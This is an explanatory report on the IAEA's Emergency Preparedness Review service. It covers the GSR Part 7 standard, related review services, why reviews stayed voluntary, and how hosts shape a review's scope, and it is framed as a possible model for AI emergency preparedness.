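# IAEA peer review of national emergency preparedness, and whether it could work for AI emergencies

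## What the IAEA reviews and the standard it uses

An Emergency Preparedness Review (EPREV) is a peer review of a country's arrangements for nuclear and radiological emergencies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has offered the service since 1999. When a government requests one, the agency sends a team of its own staff and foreign experts, who compare the country's arrangements with international safety standards and advise on what to improve. Outsiders trying to judge whether a state is ready for a serious AI incident face a similar problem, and EPREV is one working model they could learn from.

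The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna. Its statute entered into force in July 1957 and authorises it to set safety standards and help states apply them. Its Incident and Emergency Centre runs EPREV. Stephani (2025), in *GSR Part 7, Preparedness and Response for a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency*, describes the centre as the global focal point for nuclear and radiological emergencies, whether they arise from accident, negligence or a deliberate act. Two conventions date from 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident. The first obliges its parties to give early notice of accidents that could affect other countries, and the second obliges its parties to cooperate in providing help. By mid-2025, the first had 135 parties and the second 129, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025). The state where an emergency happens runs the response, while the IAEA passes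 on information, coordinates assistance and assesses how the emergency may develop.

### Emergencies and the people who respond to them

The IAEA defines a nuclear or radiological emergency as a non-routine event that calls for prompt action because of a real or perceived hazard from a nuclear chain reaction, the decay of its products, or exposure to radiation. This includes reactor accidents and also events that involve no reactor. In Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987, for example, scavengers broke open a caesium source from an abandoned radiotherapy clinic, and four people died. Because the hazard need only be perceived, the definition can also cover a false rumour of contaminated milk, which can empty shops and fill hospitals.

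The definition applies regardless of the cause. In June 2026 the head of the IAEA (2026) described a drone strike on 17 May at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates that damaged an electrical installation and made diesel backup power necessary. Plans that consider only equipment failure or human error would miss such events.

Preparedness involves many organisations because no single one can carry out the response. If a reactor loses cooling, the plant's operators see it first and have to classify the event and raise the alarm. The nuclear regulator assesses what they report and advises the government. The decision to evacuate often belongs to an interior ministry, a governor or a mayor, and police and local transport services then have to move people. Hospitals receive patients who may be contaminated, injured or just frightened. Agriculture officials decide whether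 to stop milk and vegetables from leaving the area. Classifying the accident within minutes achieves little if nobody at the local emergency office answers the phone at night.

This is why an EPREV team also asks about preparations outside the reactor site. In Hungary, for example, an IAEA team called for more training for medical staff in recognising the symptoms of radiation exposure, and for public information in more languages.

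### GSR Part 7

EPREV teams judge a country against GSR Part 7, the seventh part of the IAEA's General Safety Requirements, titled *Preparedness and Response for a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency* (2015). The agency's Board of Governors approved it in March 2015. Its publication page lists thirteen international organisations as sponsors, including the World Health Organization, the Food and Agriculture Organization and Interpol. It replaced a standard from 2002. World Nuclear News' *IAEA publishes new emergency preparedness standards* noted at the time that the new standard incorporated lessons from the Fukushima accident.

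Most of the text sets out what governments and others "shall" do, but it is not a treaty. It gains legal force in a country when that country writes it into its own rules. According to Spain's nuclear regulator, CSN (2025), most states use the IAEA's standards as a reference when they draft or change their regulations.

GSR Part 7 contains 26 requirements, and an EPREV uses 25 of them. In the IAEA's *Emergency Preparedness Review (EPREV) Guidelines* (2018), the agency sorts the 25 into three groups:

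- Four general requirements, which a state must meet before it can prepare effectively. Under Requirement 4, for instance, the government must ensure that someone assesses what could go wrong, where, and how badly.
- Fourteen requirements on the functions that are critical in a response. Requirement 9 concerns urgent protective actions, such as evacuating people, keeping them indoors or giving them iodine tablets.
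- Seven requirements on infrastructure, meaning the staff, plans, equipment and practice that keep the response functions available. Requirement 25 covers training, drills and exercises.

Requirement 3 falls outside the review because it sets out the duties of international organisations, which a host state cannot fulfil. Requirement 19 says that governments must ensure that an emergency and the response to it are analysed afterwards. An EPREV team can ask whether a country has arrangements for such an analysis, but it does not investigate how the country handled a real event, because the IAEA limits the service to arrangements and capabilities.

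The hazard assessment in Requirement 4 determines much of what follows, since a country with five power reactors needs more than a country with a few hospital sources. GSR Part 7 defines five emergency preparedness categories for this purpose:

- Category I covers facilities, such as nuclear power plants, where an event on the site could cause severe health effects beyond the fence. Authorities may have to act before any release begins.
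- Category II covers facilities, such as some research reactors, where an event could expose people off the site to doses that call for urgent or early protective action, but could not cause those severe effects.
- Category III covers facilities, such as industrial irradiators and some hospitals, where an event could call for protective action on the site but not beyond it.
- Category IV covers activities and acts that could cause an emergency in a place nobody can predict. Examples are the transport of radioactive material, the theft of a dangerous source and a "dirty bomb".
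- Category V covers areas of a country that lie within the emergency planning zones or distances of a Category I or II facility in another country.

The standard is therefore relevant to nearly all states. Latvia has no nuclear power plants and its research reactor has been out of use since 1998, but it still requested an EPREV. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews Latvia's safety framework* lists the medical, scientific and industrial radiation sources that remain in the country.

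Requirement 26, the last in the standard, calls for states to have a quality management programme that includes periodic, independent appraisals, and to take part in international ones. The IAEA presents hosting an EPREV as one way to apply this requirement, but each government decides whether to request one.

### The revision that began in 2025

The IAEA is now rewriting the standard. The committee that advises the agency on emergency standards approved planning for a revision in November 2022, set up working groups to study the text in June 2023 and backed a large-scale rewrite in November 2024. The IAEA formally opened the revision in March 2025.

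One reason for the rewrite matters for EPREV. The February 2025 version of the project plan, the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025), describes the current text as "mainly regulator oriented" and notes that it leaves out national civil protection services and disaster recovery agencies, an awkward gap in a standard for judging a whole government. The duties still apply to these bodies because the text refers to "response organizations" in general, but the people who would run an evacuation have to work out for themselves which paragraphs apply to them.

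The rewrite would also replace the three groups of requirements with chapters on preparedness, response and the transition out of an emergency. This change was evidently contentious. The 3 June version of the *Document Preparation Profile* (2025), written after a meeting of the IAEA's Commission on Safety Standards, would have kept the existing structure, but the new structure returned two weeks later.

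It is less clear which new dangers the text will cover. The February plan named pandemics and martial law as topics to add, but the June plan left out the list and kept the colon that introduced it. Germany and South Korea pointed this out in comments collected in the IAEA's *Form for Comments* (2025), and the agency deleted the passage. Pakistan asked the drafters to consider war alongside Covid-19 as a source of disruption, since fighting can keep staff away, cut communications and block access to a plant. The agency postponed that question until the drafting stage.

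CSN reported that the Commission approved the proposal to revise the requirements in December 2025. The list of decisions from the same meeting published by Rostechnadzor (2025), the Russian regulator, does not include the approval. GRS's *DS558*, a German tracking page for the project, still showed the proposal at the Commission's approval step in 2026. The Commission was considering a plan for the revision, not the new text itself. The June version of the *Document Preparation Profile* (2025) schedules drafting from early 2026, a first committee review in late 2027, approval by the Board in early 2030 and publication a few months later. The Commission has supported cutting two rounds of review to one, which might shorten this schedule. EPREV teams will keep using the 2015 requirements until the new text is published, and a country that hosts reviews before and after the change will have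 two sets of findings that are not fully comparable.

### EPREV, IRRS and OSART

The IAEA runs several review services and has divided the work among them to avoid reviewing the same thing twice. Two of the others help explain what an EPREV leaves out.

The Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) examines the body that regulates nuclear and radiation safety, along with the laws and government policy behind it. Its teams look at how the regulator licenses, inspects and punishes, and emergencies are one topic among many. The IAEA's *Assessment of National EPR Capabilities* (2013), a set of training slides, gives sample questions for the emergency part of an IRRS mission: whether the regulations cover everything in the emergency standard that falls under the regulator, and how the regulator checks that licence holders comply. These questions cover only what the regulator has authority over,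 so an IRRS team can find that a regulator supervises emergency plans well and still learn very little about whether the ambulance service could carry out its part.

An Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) visits a single nuclear power plant and studies how the operator runs it, including its on-site emergency arrangements. It does not assess the national response beyond the plant.

The IAEA calls EPREV its only review service to cover national emergency arrangements comprehensively. EPREV focuses on whether the arrangements of different organisations fit together. Its teams do not examine the detailed legal and regulatory framework, which IRRS reviews, or arrangements inside nuclear power plants, which OSART reviews. They look at a plant only where its staff must work with outside authorities. They also exclude floods, chemical accidents and other conventional disasters, except where the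 same arrangements would be used in a nuclear or radiological emergency. They consider terrorism and sabotage only as causes of such an emergency.

The division saves effort, but a favourable EPREV report leaves a lot out. If a country has hosted no recent OSART mission, foreign reviewers may have examined how its plants call for help but not how plant crews would manage the first hour of an emergency. EPREV teams can read earlier IRRS and OSART reports if they exist and confidentiality allows.

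EPREV is also the least used of the three. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA carried out six IRRS missions and four OSART missions, plus follow-up visits for both. For EPREV, its report mentions only preparations for the mission to Latvia. The agency first published the EPREV guidelines in its Services Series in 2018, after running missions for 19 years.

### Peer review, audit, inspection and verification

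People use these four words loosely, and the differences decide how much weight an EPREV can bear.

In a peer review, practitioners from similar organisations elsewhere study someone's work and offer advice. In an audit, the examiner checks whether records and procedures conform to fixed criteria. An inspection depends on authority. A nuclear regulator, for example, can enter a plant, demand documents and order a repair or a shutdown if it finds a breach. Verification refers to what an examination establishes. To verify a state's claim is to show whether it is true using evidence the state does not control, which an inspection may or may not do.

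EPREV resembles an audit in that the team works through a list of written requirements. But the IAEA tells reviewers that a state can meet the standards in more than one way, and that they should use their judgement and allow for national circumstances. The host supplies most of what the team sees, and the team has no power to enter a building uninvited or order a change.

The IAEA does verify states' claims in another part of its work. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, which check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The state declares what it holds. Inspectors then measure the material, take samples, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it between visits. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019*, in a consultation response updated in April 2026, describes safeguards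 as ensuring that states meet international legal obligations through verification and reporting. An EPREV host has no comparable obligation to let the team check its claims.

An EPREV team's final report goes to the government that invited the team. By contrast, in June 2026 the Director General sent the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran, to the agency's Board and the United Nations Security Council at the same time.

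Binding agreements also have limits. That same month, the head of the IAEA told the Board that the conflict in Iran and the Gulf was harming the safeguards regime. But safeguards inspectors can weigh uranium, and even a treaty would not let an EPREV team measure whether a hospital would recognise radiation sickness or a governor would order an evacuation in time. Reviewers have to judge such things from documents, interviews, visits and sometimes an exercise, and their own experience is the main check on those judgments.

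## Who asks for a review and why it stayed voluntary

### How a government asks and who pays

A government requests an EPREV through its Permanent Mission, the diplomatic office that represents it at the IAEA in Vienna. Under the IAEA's 2018 guidelines, the request includes a preferred date, a proposed scope and a way of paying for the review. It also names a senior official to coordinate the review and lists every organisation that would take part, so a regulator that wants a review will normally have to consult the interior ministry, the health service and others before the government sends the request.

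The agency usually acknowledges the request with a formal letter and appoints its own coordinator. Since 2016 the host has also had to complete a self-assessment against GSR Part 7, which the coordinator looks at before the agency commits to the mission. If training or other practical help seems likely to do more good than a review, the agency can postpone the mission and arrange that help, usually through its Department of Technical Cooperation.

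A review has no fixed price. The guidelines include a model agreement in which the host government shares the cost with another source, such as an IAEA technical cooperation project. The host and the IAEA agree on who pays for the experts' flights, hotels and meals, and the host normally covers travel inside the country. A typical team has up to eight members and stays for 6 to 12 days, so these costs are small for a government. The time that officials in a dozen organisations spend preparing probably costs more. A poor country can host a review if the agency finds money for it, but the agency accepts requests only when funding and scheduling allow.

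### Why governments ask

Officially, states request a review to get advice. They can raise specific problems with people who have dealt with them elsewhere, and they still decide what to do afterwards. Michael Scott, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission official who has led several EPREV teams, told the IAEA (2019) that the host state has to find its own solutions, so a mission does not set out to "solve" issues.

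Some hosts also gain leverage within their own governments. A radiation regulator cannot order an interior ministry to write an evacuation plan or a finance ministry to pay for a laboratory, but it can point to a finding by foreign experts that names the body responsible. The agency comes close to acknowledging this motive in its guidelines, which list raising the profile of emergency preparedness and engaging senior officials among the benefits of a mission. In Finland, where the radiation regulator STUK hosted a review in 2026, the team called for stronger national coordination. According to World Nuclear News' *Finland's readiness for nuclear emergencies assessed by IAEA*, STUK director Karim Peltonen welcomed the findings as useful for coordinating everyone involved. That fits the leverage explanation but does not prove that STUK wanted the review for this reason.

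Other requests come from countries building their first nuclear power plant. The United Arab Emirates asked for a follow-up mission in 2019 as its first plant neared completion, and the head of its nuclear regulator, Christer Viktorsson, said earlier missions had helped build the country's emergency system. BelTA's *Belarus to host IAEA nuclear infrastructure review mission in 2019* (2017) reported that Belarus had scheduled an EPREV for 2018 and reviews of its nuclear infrastructure and operational safety for 2019. Its plant at Ostrovets is about 50 kilometres from Vilnius, and Lithuania opposed the project from the start, so Belarus had to reassure people abroad as well as build a new system.

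Reassurance can also be about foreign policy as much as radiation. Peltonen, for example, presented the Finnish mission as a sign of commitment to "the rule-based world order".

These motives affect what the host shows the reviewers. An agency that wants advice or a bigger budget has reason to show them its weak spots, while a government that wants to calm a neighbour has reason to steer them towards its strong ones. Most requests probably involve both motives, and it will not be clear from the formal letter how much each one matters.

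### How many reviews there have been

By 2019, the service's twentieth year, the IAEA had carried out 48 EPREV missions in 43 countries, or about 2.4 missions a year. Those countries made up roughly a quarter of the agency's members at the time. At most five of the missions were return visits of any kind.

Missions took place at an uneven pace. The IAEA's *Peer Review and Advisory Services Calendar* lists missions to North Macedonia and Malaysia within a month of each other in 2009. The agency reviewed Hungary and Indonesia in 2016, and Belarus and Cuba in 2018. In 2019 Juan Carlos Lentijo, then head of its safety and security department, saw growing interest in the service, particularly from countries with nuclear power plants, and gave Canada's recent review as an example.

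There has been little sign of growth since then. Several of the later missions, including those in Slovenia, Hungary and Canada, were follow-ups to reviews from the previous decade. The IAEA's safety report for July 2023 to June 2024 lists four IRRS and five OSART missions but no EPREV. The next year's report lists no completed EPREV and six IRRS missions, one of which examined the IAEA's own internal regulator rather than a state's.

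These annual reports may be incomplete. The IAEA's *Peer Review and Advisory Services Calendar*, as of summer 2025, includes a January 2025 OSART mission to Novovoronezh, Russia, that is missing from the annual report. But none of the twelve missions the calendar lists between December 2024 and June 2025 is an EPREV either.

Two full reviews then took place, in Latvia in October 2025 and in Finland in 2026. Finland had told other governments in an earlier report that it planned its mission for 2023–2024, so the mission came at least a year late. Adding these two reviews and the known follow-ups to the 2019 figure gives 51 to 54 missions by early December 2026. The total is a range because the 2019 figure may already include some of the follow-ups. Any missions the agency did not publicise would raise the total.

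OSART is a much larger service than EPREV. By the end of 2024 it had completed 227 missions and 167 follow-ups in a little over 40 years, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025). Mission counts somewhat exaggerate the difference, because a country with ten plants can host ten OSART missions but needs only one EPREV. European Union law adds to demand for IRRS by requiring member states to submit their nuclear regulators to periodic peer review. Many countries have now been through two full IRRS cycles, and the IAEA has designed a shorter mission for them as a result.

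### Who is missing

The United States, France, China, Russia and Japan do not appear to have hosted an EPREV. The first four together have more than half of the world's operating power reactors, and Japan had the Fukushima accident.

These countries do accept other foreign reviews. France receives OSART teams regularly, China hosted an IRRS mission in the summer of 2025, and the United States has hosted both services. American and French officials also lead EPREV teams elsewhere. Scott works for the US regulator, and Olivier Isnard of the French nuclear safety authority led the mission to Finland. But these countries do not seem to have invited a team to review how their own ministries, regions, hospitals and police would work together in an emergency.

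EPREV has reviewed few of the countries with the most reactors, and we can only guess why. A large federal state would have to bring far more organisations into a review, and its officials may expect to learn less from a small team of visitors. They may also dislike having a published list of gaps that cross ministerial boundaries.

This makes it hard to generalize from the results to all members. Suppose that 34 of the 43 countries reviewed by 2019, or 79%, met a particular requirement. The agency had about 170 members, and the other 127 or so might all have met the requirement or all have failed it. Without further assumptions, the share of all members meeting it could be anywhere from 20% to 95%.

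It is unclear whether the reviewed countries are better or worse prepared than the rest. Confident governments may volunteer because they expect praise, which would make the world look better prepared than it is. Governments that know they need help may volunteer to get it, which would make the world look worse prepared. The agency also postpones missions to countries that need basic help first, so some of the weakest may never be reviewed. Hosts choose when to be reviewed, and the 2009 results are based on an older standard than the 2018 results.

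The IAEA also identifies trends from entries in EPRIMS, an online system for which 142 countries had appointed a coordinator by June 2025. EPRIMS covers far more of the world than EPREV does, but it relies on governments to rate their own arrangements.

### The proposal for random reviews in 2011

At a ministerial conference in Vienna on 20 June 2011, after the Fukushima accident, IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano proposed a different way of choosing whom to review. He asked countries to assess the safety of their own nuclear power plants promptly and suggested that the IAEA check a random sample of them, for example one plant in ten over three years. He argued that operators would have an extra incentive to keep standards high if they knew any plant could be chosen.

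The proposal concerned plant safety, so it would have expanded a service more like OSART than EPREV. But it addressed a weakness of both, which is that they review only volunteers. Reviewing one in ten of the world's roughly 440 reactors would have meant about 44 reviews. A random sample of that size could estimate the share of reactors with a particular fault to within about 14 percentage points, even if many owners were reluctant to be reviewed. Reviews of volunteers can't support such an estimate, however many there are, because nobody knows how the volunteers differ from the rest.

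Many governments resisted, and successive drafts of the agency's response over the summer emphasized consent more and more. According to press reports at the time, Germany, France and Switzerland were among the countries that wanted a stronger text, while the United States, China and India were among those that wanted safety to remain firmly a national responsibility.

The IAEA's Board of Governors adopted the Action Plan on Nuclear Safety on 13 September 2011, and its General Conference endorsed it nine days later. The plan no longer included random selection. It asked each country with nuclear power plants to "voluntarily host" at least one OSART mission within three years, as well as regular IRRS missions. It also called on states to review their own emergency arrangements promptly and at regular intervals, with EPREV missions available on request. The plan told the IAEA to publish where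 and when its reviews took place, and to publish the results if the country concerned agreed.

The main argument against compulsory reviews was sovereignty. Under international nuclear law, the state with jurisdiction over a plant is responsible for its safety, and the IAEA's statute gives the agency no general right to enter a plant and check its safety. Opponents feared that compulsory reviews would blur that responsibility, because a government might rely on a favourable IAEA report instead of its own regulator. Supporters replied that fallout crosses borders, so neighbouring countries have a legitimate interest in how a plant is run. Both arguments are reasonable, but sovereignty only explains why a new system would have needed states' consent, and is not a reason for them to refuse.

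The second objection was that the reviews would take too many resources. Amano's example implied about 15 reviews a year, while OSART has averaged between five and six over its lifetime. The agency would have needed many more experienced reviewers, and would have had to borrow most of them from regulators and operators that were busy with their own checks after Fukushima. Operators also already received reviews from the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body. The demand on resources was a serious difficulty in 2011, though a smaller sample or a longer period would have eased it.

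The effect of compulsion on candour is harder to settle. People in a voluntary review can admit problems because they invited the reviewers and face no penalty. The argument against compulsion is that people would treat the reviewers as inspectors and prepare their answers with a lawyer. Supporters of compulsion could answer that a compulsory review at least reaches places whose owners would never have asked for one.

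A compulsory review need not lead to compulsory consequences, though much of the candour argument assumes it must. A plant chosen by lot could receive the same confidential advice as one that volunteered, with no fine or shutdown. Some managers would still be more guarded because they did not ask for the visit, but the threat would be much smaller than in a regulatory inspection. States never tried this arrangement, so how much more guarded managers would be is unknown.

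Encouragement alone does not seem to have increased demand for EPREV. The IAEA's *Building on a Decade of Emergency Preparedness Review Missions* (2014) reported that more than 30 countries had requested one over the previous ten years, or about three a year. The known totals for 2016 and 2018 are two each.

### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

States had already accepted a compulsory form of peer review before Fukushima, although it is done through written reports and meetings. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which entered into force in October 1996, covers land-based civil nuclear power plants. It requires its parties to report to one another on how they meet its terms, which include having emergency plans for the area around a plant and testing them regularly. The parties must also attend meetings to discuss the reports, normally every three years.

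For the meeting in April 2026, governments had to submit their reports by September 2025. Other parties then had until mid-December to send written questions and comments, and the answers were due in March. In Vienna the parties split into seven groups, each including countries with large, small and no nuclear programmes. Each government presented its report to its group and took further questions. The group then agreed a short review of the country by consensus, which makes it hard to record a criticism the country rejects.

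The process can show EPREV findings to other governments, because the reports also cover what a country has done about the results of earlier peer review missions. It also generates a lot of scrutiny. *Summary Report*, by the meeting's president and vice-presidents (Mansoor, Ichii and Strand, 2026), counts 5,481 written questions, of which only 79 received no answer. But nobody visits a site or watches an exercise as part of the review, and governments noted differences in how the groups evaluated countries, despite checklists meant to help them award praise more consistently.

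Thirteen of the 98 parties submitted no report: Angola, Benin, Bolivia, Cambodia, Congo, Lebanon, Liberia, Libya, Madagascar, Mali, Moldova, Myanmar and Tunisia. Nine of them did not attend the meeting either, and the other four came but gave no presentation. Eleven other parties, including China, reported late.

None of the thirteen has a nuclear power plant, so the number is less bad than it looks. Every party with a plant submitted a report, though some were late. The convention has therefore covered the countries that matter most much better than EPREV has, which suggests that a legal duty can work reasonably well without a penalty. But Bangladesh, which is building its first nuclear power plant, was one of three parties that did not respond to their written questions. Iran operates a plant at Bushehr but has never joined the convention, so it has no duty to report.

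The missing reports drew no sanction because the convention does not provide for one. Its designers intended it to work through shared interest and peer pressure. The summary report lists the countries that failed to report or attend, so they did face some publicity. Mansoor and colleagues recorded that parties are "highly encouraged" to take part in the whole process, and asked the IAEA to continue its training before the next meeting in April 2029. The presidents of the previous two review meetings had noted a similar problem with participation. This time the parties also asked the agency to consider absences when it draws up the timetable.

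## Agreeing the scope and preparing the evidence

An EPREV team spends less than two weeks in the host country, but preparing for the visit can take more than a year. Canada sent the IAEA its first self-assessment in early 2018 and received the team in June 2019. While preparing, the host and the IAEA agree on which facilities the team will consider, whom it will meet and what it will read, and these decisions limit what the team can find.

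### The self-assessment

The host begins by rating its own arrangements in EPRIMS, which the IAEA launched in 2015. Each country registers at least one coordinator, who can add any number of other users. Officials can enter separate information for each emergency preparedness category, according to the IAEA's leaflet *EPRIMS* (2020). Separate entries are useful because a country may be ready for an accident at a power plant but not know how to respond if a hospital's radioactive source is lost.

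Everyone with a role in an emergency should take part in the review. The EPREV Steering Committee's *IAEA EPREV Mission to Canada 2019* (2020), a presentation by the officials who oversaw the Canadian review, lists 39 organisations on the host's side, including an ambulance service, the Red Cross and a group of volunteer wardens.

For each requirement in GSR Part 7, the officials choose one of six ratings:

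1. The country fully meets the requirement.
2. It almost fully meets the requirement.
3. It partly meets the requirement, the gap is fairly small, and there is a plan to close it.
4. It partly meets the requirement, the gap is somewhat significant, and there is a plan to close it.
5. It partly meets the requirement, and the gap is very significant.
6. It has no arrangements and has taken no steps towards any.

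The scale combines the size of a gap with whether there is a plan to close it. A country with a moderate gap and no plan fits none of the six ratings, so its officials have to choose one that is too high or too low. They could also write a quick plan and take the better rating, although nothing would have changed for emergency responders.

The IAEA's coordinator uses the ratings to decide which areas the team should examine closely and which experts it needs. The team does not check the ratings one by one during the mission. If a health ministry overrates itself, the team may arrive without anyone who knows much about treating radiation injuries.

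Still, officials usually know their own gaps better than visiting reviewers do, and rating themselves forces them to read the standard. The Canadian committee ran a workshop on GSR Part 7 and named a candid self-assessment as one of the keys to its success. The IAEA also uses a rough test of candour. It aims for hosts to have identified, before the review, 75% of the problems behind its recommendations.

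A government can also use EPRIMS to decide whether it wants a review. Tom van Galen of the Dutch nuclear regulator told the IAEA that the Netherlands was considering a mission but first wanted to see how its arrangements compared with the standards. This is sensible, but a government that finds embarrassing gaps can then decide not to request a review.

Each country chooses who else can see its self-assessment. Canada let every EPRIMS user see its own, and the review team listed this as a good practice, a label the IAEA reserves for practices that go beyond what it generally sees elsewhere. Most countries presumably restrict access more.

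The IAEA can postpone a mission to provide training first, which makes sense when a country has no national emergency plan and doesn't need a team of eight foreign reviewers to identify that gap. The IAEA's coordinator decides whether to postpone after consulting the host's coordinator, mainly on the basis of the host's self-ratings, but no set score triggers a postponement. A government that rates itself too generously may therefore go straight to a review when a harsher self-rating might have led to training instead. A postponed mission also produces no report, so outsiders may never learn why it did not take place.

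### From the preparatory meeting to the team's arrival

The IAEA guidelines set out the following timetable.

| Time before the mission | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 7 months | The IAEA sends the host sample terms of reference |
| At least 6 months | The two sides hold a preparatory meeting, and the IAEA sends the final terms within a month |
| 3–4 months | They agree on the members of the team |
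| 2 months | The host hands over its documents |
| 2 weeks | Reviewers submit their first impressions and training results, and the host sends the final schedule |

The preparatory meeting normally takes two days in the host country. The team leader and the IAEA's coordinator meet the host's coordinator and senior people from the main organisations involved. The host presents its arrangements and self-assessment results. The participants then work through a draft of the terms of reference, which record the scope, the dates, the team, the places to visit and many practical details, including a shredder for the team's workroom.

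The preparatory meeting takes place at least six months before the mission. Hungary held its meeting in June 2015 for a mission in June 2016, and Canada held one 13 months ahead. A long lead time lets the host fix problems before the team arrives. This is good for safety, but the team may then see arrangements that are newer and less familiar to staff than the documents suggest.

The documents include laws, the national hazard assessment, emergency plans, training programmes and a draft action plan. Canada sent more than 90 in March 2019, shortly before the deadline. The IAEA wants reviewers to have 45 days to read everything, so a host that sends the documents two weeks late cuts their reading time by almost a third.

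The full list of documents in the guidelines also includes evaluations of past exercises and reports on how the country handled real emergencies. These are probably the most revealing documents a host has, because they describe what people did when they had to use the plan. But the sample terms of reference leave them out of the minimum package, which the IAEA uses to judge whether a host's documents are complete. The IAEA can therefore judge a host's documents complete even if they include no account of an exercise that went wrong. The host and the IAEA can add such accounts to the terms, and reviewers can ask for them later.

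After reading the documents, each reviewer writes a first-impressions report naming the issues to pursue. The agency aims for these reports to identify half of the priority issues, so it evidently expects the rest to emerge only from interviews and site visits.

Canada's organisers later suggested that review teams should learn more about the host's system of government beforehand, and name their areas of focus earlier so that organisations could gather the right material. This would save time during a short mission, but it would also give less candid hosts longer to rehearse. The Canadians say they avoided that risk by committing to unscripted interviews.

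### Choosing and training the team

The IAEA looks for reviewers who know its standards well, write good English and have practical experience with the kinds of facilities under review. The team leader needs at least seven years of experience in emergency preparedness. Half of the team should have worked on audits or evaluations. At least one member should know EPREV from an earlier mission, and at least one should be new to it, so that the agency does not run out of reviewers.

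Every team member must have completed a home-based course on the EPREV method within the previous 12 months, and the team gets a refresher the day before the mission opens. The training is meant to stop reviewers from different countries from applying the same requirement in different ways.

At least one member should also speak the host's language, because otherwise the team depends on the host to explain anything that hasn't been translated. This is easier to arrange for Canada than for Latvia, where the six reviewers came from the United Arab Emirates, Bulgaria, Indonesia, Portugal, Finland and the IAEA, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

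The agency consults the host when it recruits the experts. A host may reasonably ask for someone who knows its type of reactor, or point out that a candidate has worked for one of its suppliers. It may also object to someone known for asking difficult questions. The guidelines give the host no formal veto, but the host issues visas and security clearances, so it could still keep an expert off the team.

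### What the host can limit

The terms of reference let a host narrow the review, mainly through limits on preparedness categories, sites, interviewees, exercises, translation, observers and the handling of confidential material. Most of these limits require the IAEA's agreement, but the IAEA has little bargaining power because the host can withdraw its invitation.

The most important decision about scope is which preparedness categories to include. A host can ask for a review of all of them or only of, say, nuclear power plants. A small team that tries to cover every kind of emergency in ten days will cover some thinly, so a narrower review can be better. Canada limited its mission to Category I, the nuclear power plants, and the team still had to understand the separate emergency systems of two provinces. But a host can also use a narrower scope to leave out the category in which it is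 weakest.

A host may also leave something out unintentionally, because the categories come from its own hazard assessment, which may be wrong. The team reviewing Latvia advised the country to bring its hazard assessments into line with international standards. In Hungary, an isotope company was classed as a Category II facility, but the review team received no modelling of accidents there that would require urgent protective action off the site.

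The parties then choose which sites to visit. The IAEA wants to limit travel time and asks them to consider the self-assessment and the scope when choosing. In Canada the mission concentrated on the Darlington and Point Lepreau plants. The self-assessment and the documents also covered Bruce and Pickering, which had 14 of the country's 19 power reactors. Reviewers can learn a lot from one well-chosen plant, but a host that proposes the sites will be tempted to propose its best ones. The schedule can change during the mission only if both sides agree, so reviewers cannot add a visit on their own.

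Much the same is true of interviewees. The host knows who does what, and the IAEA would find it hard to draw up the list from Vienna. But senior officials tend to describe the plan as written, while staff on the night shift may never have read it. The guidelines help a little by including a table of which kinds of organisation normally have to meet each paragraph of GSR Part 7. An experienced team leader can use it to notice at the preparatory meeting that, for example, nobody from local government is on the list.

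The mission can include an exercise only if the two sides agree to it at the preparatory meeting. An exercise takes up a lot of a short mission, but without one, reviewers may see good plans and miss, for example, that two control centres cannot reach each other by radio.

Limits on translation are easy to justify because emergency plans can run to thousands of pages. The host can translate a document in full, summarise it or translate selected sections. For an individual facility's emergency plan, the sample terms require only the table of contents and the sections on assessment and on working with outside authorities to be in English. A list is enough for emergency procedures. But staffing tables and call-out instructions are often left untranslated, and these can show problems such as a plan's dependence on one person who retired last year.

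Observers can join the team only if the host's coordinator agrees. Japan sent an observer to Canada's review. Keeping observers out probably hides little, because they mostly come to learn, but it means fewer outsiders know how the review went.

Confidentiality is harder to judge. The host marks sensitive information, and the two coordinators agree on who may see it. A government has good reason not to give foreign reviewers a full account of how its guards would respond to an attack, but attacks can cause radiation emergencies too, and the people planning evacuations need to know roughly what to expect. The IAEA's *Peer Appraisal of the Arrangements in Canada Regarding Preparedness and Response* (2019) reports that the provincial hazard assessments did not explicitly incorporate the results of the security threat assessment. In a more secretive country, a review team might not be shown enough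 to notice such a gap.

### What every review leaves out

Even a host that wants the widest possible review cannot normally include the areas that OSART or IRRS covers. The sample terms, for instance, exclude the protection of staff on a nuclear power plant's site and the procedures operators follow to bring the reactor under control. The review also excludes the country's general system for handling all hazards.

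Leaving out the general emergency system carries the most risk, because a nuclear evacuation would use the same roads, buses and commanders as a flood evacuation. If the national disaster agency is badly run, its radiation plans will suffer too. The review team can detect some of these problems, because GSR Part 7 requires nuclear arrangements to fit into the general system and reviewers have to examine how they fit.

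These boundaries can move. Canada was due to host an IRRS mission in September 2019, and it agreed with the IAEA to shift the emergency part of that review into the EPREV. The EPREV team could then also examine the regulations for emergency preparedness on plant sites and how the regulator inspects against them. The IAEA's *Peer Appraisal of the Arrangements in Hungary Regarding the Preparedness for Responding* (2016) reported that the backup emergency centre of the Paks nuclear power plant had too little protection from radiation. The mission to Hungary took place before the agency published the current guidelines.

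### The rule that widens a narrow review

The host can select the facilities, but the review must cover the entire framework for dealing with an emergency there, from local organisations to national ones. This makes it harder for a host to show only its best side. A government that picks its power plant, for example, must also present the county that would run the evacuation, the hospitals that would take the injured and the ministry that would pay for the response.

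The Canadian mission shows that this can work. Although its scope covered power plants, the team met federal, provincial and municipal officials. It suggested that Ontario consider designating medical staff trained in treating radiation injuries. It also found that New Brunswick's emergency plan lacked a complete hazard assessment covering other facilities, such as hospitals, and suggested that the province consider the possibility of emergencies at those facilities coinciding with one at Point Lepreau.

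But the rule covers each organisation only for its part in an emergency at the selected facilities. Reviewers may ask a hospital whether it could treat contaminated workers from the plant, but not what staff would do if one of the hospital's own radiation sources went missing. A team of eight also has to sample local organisations, and the host helps to choose the sample.

### A full and a narrow version of the same review

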